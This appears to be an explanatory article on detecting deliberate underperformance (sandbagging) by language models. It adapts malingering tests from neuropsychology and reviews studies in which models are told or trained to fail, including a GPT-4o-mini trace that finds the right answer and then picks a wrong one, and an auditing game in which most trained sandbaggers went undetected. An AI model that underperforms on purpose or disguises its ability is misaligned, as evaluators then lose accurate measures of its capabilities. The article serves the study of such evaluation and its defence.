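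On MMLU-Redux, both methods often identified the final answer near the start of the reasoning, well before a language model could predict it from the trace. On GPQA Diamond, the accuracy of early answers started at about chance and improved as the reasoning continued. Boppana and colleagues saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond, at similar accuracy, by stopping the reasoning when the classifier was confident.

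These questions had no planted shortcuts, so a high TRACE score on an easy one may mean only that the model could already answer it but kept writing. The risk of false alarms probably increases as models improve, since Boppana and colleagues found that larger models tended to reach their answers earlier.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's scores before and after training on clean questions, to see how much of an increase comes from needless reasoning. They warn that the method works less well on multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess from the options and then write a justification. If an evaluator suspects that the model is using a particular hint, replacing that hint with a wrong one is a more direct test.

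### Scores that are too low for ignorance

Neuropsychologists have long had to recognize deliberate failure. Some people exaggerate memory loss to obtain compensation or disability benefits, which clinicians call malingering. One response is the symptom validity test, in which the person repeatedly chooses between a correct option and one or more wrong ones. (Clinicians increasingly call such tests performance validity tests, as *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) does, and keep the older name for questionnaires about symptoms.)

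Someone who has no idea of the answers should score at about the level of chance. To score far below it, a person usually has to recognize the right answers and avoid them. On 40 items with four options each, blind guessing gives 10 right answers on average. The probability of three or fewer is

P(X ≤ 3) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 3

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 40. This comes to about 0.5%, so such a score is strong evidence against blind guessing.

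The test misses many people who fail on purpose. Suppose someone knows 24 of the 40 answers, avoids all of them, and guesses on the other 16 items. They will get four right on average, and the chance that they get three or fewer is about 40%. If they know 36 answers and do the same, that chance is above 99%. Checking for below-chance scores therefore works best with items that the test taker would find easy.

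Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that in laboratory studies these tests catch 40% to 60% of people who feign and clear about 95% of genuine cases. Many of the feigners who were missed had mixed right and wrong answers. Using several tests helps detect feigning. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, compared three tests among 1,032 people with alleged injuries or chronic pain and found that a set of tests was more likely to produce a below-chance score than any single test.

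How accuracy changes with item difficulty can also help reveal feigning. Orthey and colleagues describe a 100-item test on which honest people, including patients, became less accurate as the items got harder. People who were feigning scored below chance on the easy items and closer to chance on the hard ones.

An IRT model can express the same idea. With a = 1, a test taker whose ability is two units above an item's difficulty has a 98% chance of getting it right, and about a one in 700,000 chance of failing five or more of ten such items. A language model that fails that many deserves a closer look, although wrong answer keys and badly formatted answers are more ordinary explanations than sandbagging.

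Below-chance scores are harder to interpret on benchmarks than on validity tests. A validity test uses items on which a person who doesn't know the answer would choose at random, but academic questions often include wrong options that appeal to people with partial knowledge. A model that isn't sandbagging can score below chance on these questions because it has learned a common misconception. An evaluator should therefore compare a model's score with those of similar models on the same items, as well as with chance.

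### Feigned failure takes people longer

People who feign failure usually respond slowly, unlike rapid guessers. *Response Time Measures as Supplementary Validity Indicators* (2022) reviews 26 studies of memory tests and finds that feigned or otherwise invalid performance is associated with longer response times and, less certainly, more variable ones. But response time distinguished valid from invalid performance less well than accuracy did. The review suggests using response time mainly for borderline scores and for people who know that the test checks accuracy.

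People feigning impairment can respond much more slowly than others on simple tasks. *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* describes an earlier experiment in which people only had to react to a signal. Ordinary participants took 285 milliseconds on average, and people told to feign impairment took 886. A cut-off of 465 milliseconds flagged 80% of those feigning and none of the ordinary participants, but it also flagged 7% of patients with mild brain injuries and 13% of those with severe ones.

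*Using behavior and eye-fixations to detect feigned memory impairment* (Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024) shows that slowness can be a very misleading sign. Participants saw 50 drawings and later had to pick each one out from a pair. The table gives the medians for the final round.

| Group | Correct, out of 50 | Total response time |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, honest | 50 | 60 seconds |
| Healthy, told to feign | 26 | 89 seconds |
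| Multiple sclerosis, honest | 50 | 88 seconds |

Accuracy separated the people who were feigning from both honest groups almost perfectly, but time did not separate them from the patients at all. When cut-offs for total time were set to pass at least 90% of the healthy honest group, they flagged between a third and a half of those feigning, depending on the round. They also flagged between 29% and 50% of the patients.

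How response times change between tasks may be more useful for detecting feigning than overall slowness. In a companion study of choice reactions, people who were feigning exaggerated their slowness much more on a simple task than on a complex one. A score based on this difference correctly classified 87% of them and more than 99% of the control group. In the hierarchical model, a person who is slow on everything just has a low speed, τ, but someone who slows down too much on easy items also has large positive residuals on those items.

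### Small models told to fail

Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, tried symptom validity testing on language models in two experiments published in April 2026. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), three small models answered 2,000 ten-option MMLU-Pro questions, first normally and then with an instruction to underperform deliberately.

If the models had identified the right answers and avoided them, they should have scored below 10%, but the lowest score in any of the four subjects tested was 15.6%. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly gave their usual answers despite the instruction. Llama-3-8B became much less accurate, but largely because it chose option E or F for 58% of its answers.

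Llama's accuracy on physics questions whose correct option was E rose by 33 percentage points when it was supposed to fail, which is the clearest sign that it was not avoiding right answers. This looks more like careless guessing than human malingering. E and F are the middle options of ten, and the quickest Finnish students also favoured the middle options on some items.

Two of the models could avoid right answers when given a more specific instruction. When they were told to pick the least likely option, Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.4% in economics and Phi's to 3.0% in two subjects. They apparently did not use this ability when told to underperform.

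The options had always appeared in the same order, so E and F might have been chosen because the wrong answers there were especially attractive. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by moving every option to a new position. While sandbagging, Llama still chose E about half the time. It was right on 72.1% of questions when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly.

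On individual questions, however, Llama chose the same letter before and after the change only 37% of the time, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as evidence of a fixed position rule. Llama seems to have a strong overall preference for a few positions but not to follow a fixed rule on every question.

An evaluator can check for this preference with little effort by comparing how often a model picks each option with its usual pattern. But the evidence comes from one small model that followed a direct instruction. Cacioli cautions that more capable models may fail in other ways, and that nobody knows how often unusual prompts shift a model's choices when it isn't sandbagging. The models also had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so there were no reasoning traces to measure.

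### Length during deliberate failure

No published study appears to have directly measured how sandbagging affects the length of reasoning traces. If models behaved like people who fake poor performance, sandbagging should lengthen their traces, because a model would find the right answer first and then choose a wrong one.

Some sandbagging traces contain the full correct calculation plus an explanation of the deliberate mistake. In an example from *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini correctly adds 385 and 898, identifies D as the correct option, and then writes that it must select an incorrect answer.

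The extra text would be obvious on a short sum but not on a hard problem. Fifty additional tokens would double a 50-token trace but lengthen a 5,000-token trace by only 1%, or 0.01 on the log scale, which is too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation between attempts. A model might also fail without attempting the problem, which would make its trace unusually short. The human evidence therefore doesn't establish even whether the trace would be longer or shorter.

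Current studies use the content of the trace to identify sandbagging. *Propensities Please* (October 2026) tells a model that it has answered ten questions correctly and that developers will remove the sabotage abilities of any model that gets more than ten right. It counts a wrong answer as sandbagging only if another language model reads the full transcript and judges that the mistake was deliberate. The analysis includes only questions that the tested model answered correctly under an ordinary prompt.

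Researchers could use the same design to measure length by comparing the two traces for each question. If log length has a standard deviation of 0.5 between attempts, they would need about 430 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase. They would also need a control prompt of similar length and tone that gives the model no reason to fail, because a model may write more just to discuss the threat.

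A longer trace would still be hard to interpret, because failed attempts are usually longer anyway. The researchers would have to compare deliberate failures with honest ones. Slowness helps to distinguish people who are feigning from people who have given up, but a long trace may not show whether a model failed deliberately or tried and failed.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most demanding test of sandbagging detection so far, which did not depend on reasoning length. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team had to identify those models. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and the models' internal states, the second team classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

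Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored every sandbagging model to full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it was much less reliable for identifying which models were sandbagging. The sandbagging models may also differ from future ones. The first team trained them directly to underperform, so they could underperform without reasoning about it in a trace. Models that sandbag without being directly trained to may be harder to restore.

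### What to do with one very short trace

Suppose a model usually needs about 3,000 tokens for an item like the one an evaluator is checking, and this time it wrote 600. In the hierarchical model, the expected log length is 8 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The standardized residual is

z = (ln 600 − 8) / 0.5 = (6.40 − 8) / 0.5 ≈ −3.2

If log lengths follow a normal curve, a trace this short or shorter should occur about seven times in 10,000. A large evaluation in which twenty models each answer 500 items would therefore produce about seven such traces by chance. Real log lengths may also have more extreme values than a normal curve predicts.

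The evaluator should first check that the count is complete and that nothing cut the response short, then repeat the item. With 16 more attempts, the standard error of the average log length is 0.125. If the average is close to 8, the original trace was probably short by chance. If it stays near 6.4, something makes this model's responses to the item short, and further tests can help identify the cause.

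| Explanation | Repeat test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different effort setting | Run other items at the original setting and at the usual one | All items are shorter by a similar factor at the original setting |
| Memorized answer | Change the numbers so that the answer changes | Traces get longer, or the model gives the old answer |
| Efficient method | Change the numbers so that the answer changes | Traces stay short and the new answers are right |
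| Hint in the prompt | Replace the hint with a wrong one | The model adopts the wrong answer |
| Guess | Repeat the item with the options in new orders | The chosen answer varies and accuracy is near chance |

The effort setting is the easiest to rule out. A setting that cuts every trace to a fifth of its usual length lowers log length by 1.6, enough to produce a residual of −3.2 on every item. Hundreds of such residuals would all have the same cause, so treating them as separate warnings would be a mistake.

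If the 600-token answer was right, memory, a good method and a hint are all more plausible explanations than sandbagging. If it was wrong, the model may have guessed, misread the question or failed on purpose, and the residual can't distinguish between these. The evaluator would learn more by testing the model on much easier items of the same kind and checking whether its errors favour certain option positions. If the model's weights are available, the evaluator could also train it on one correct demonstration. A large gain would show that the model can do better than its original score, but it would not prove that the failure was deliberate, because Taylor and colleagues also saw gains in some honest models.
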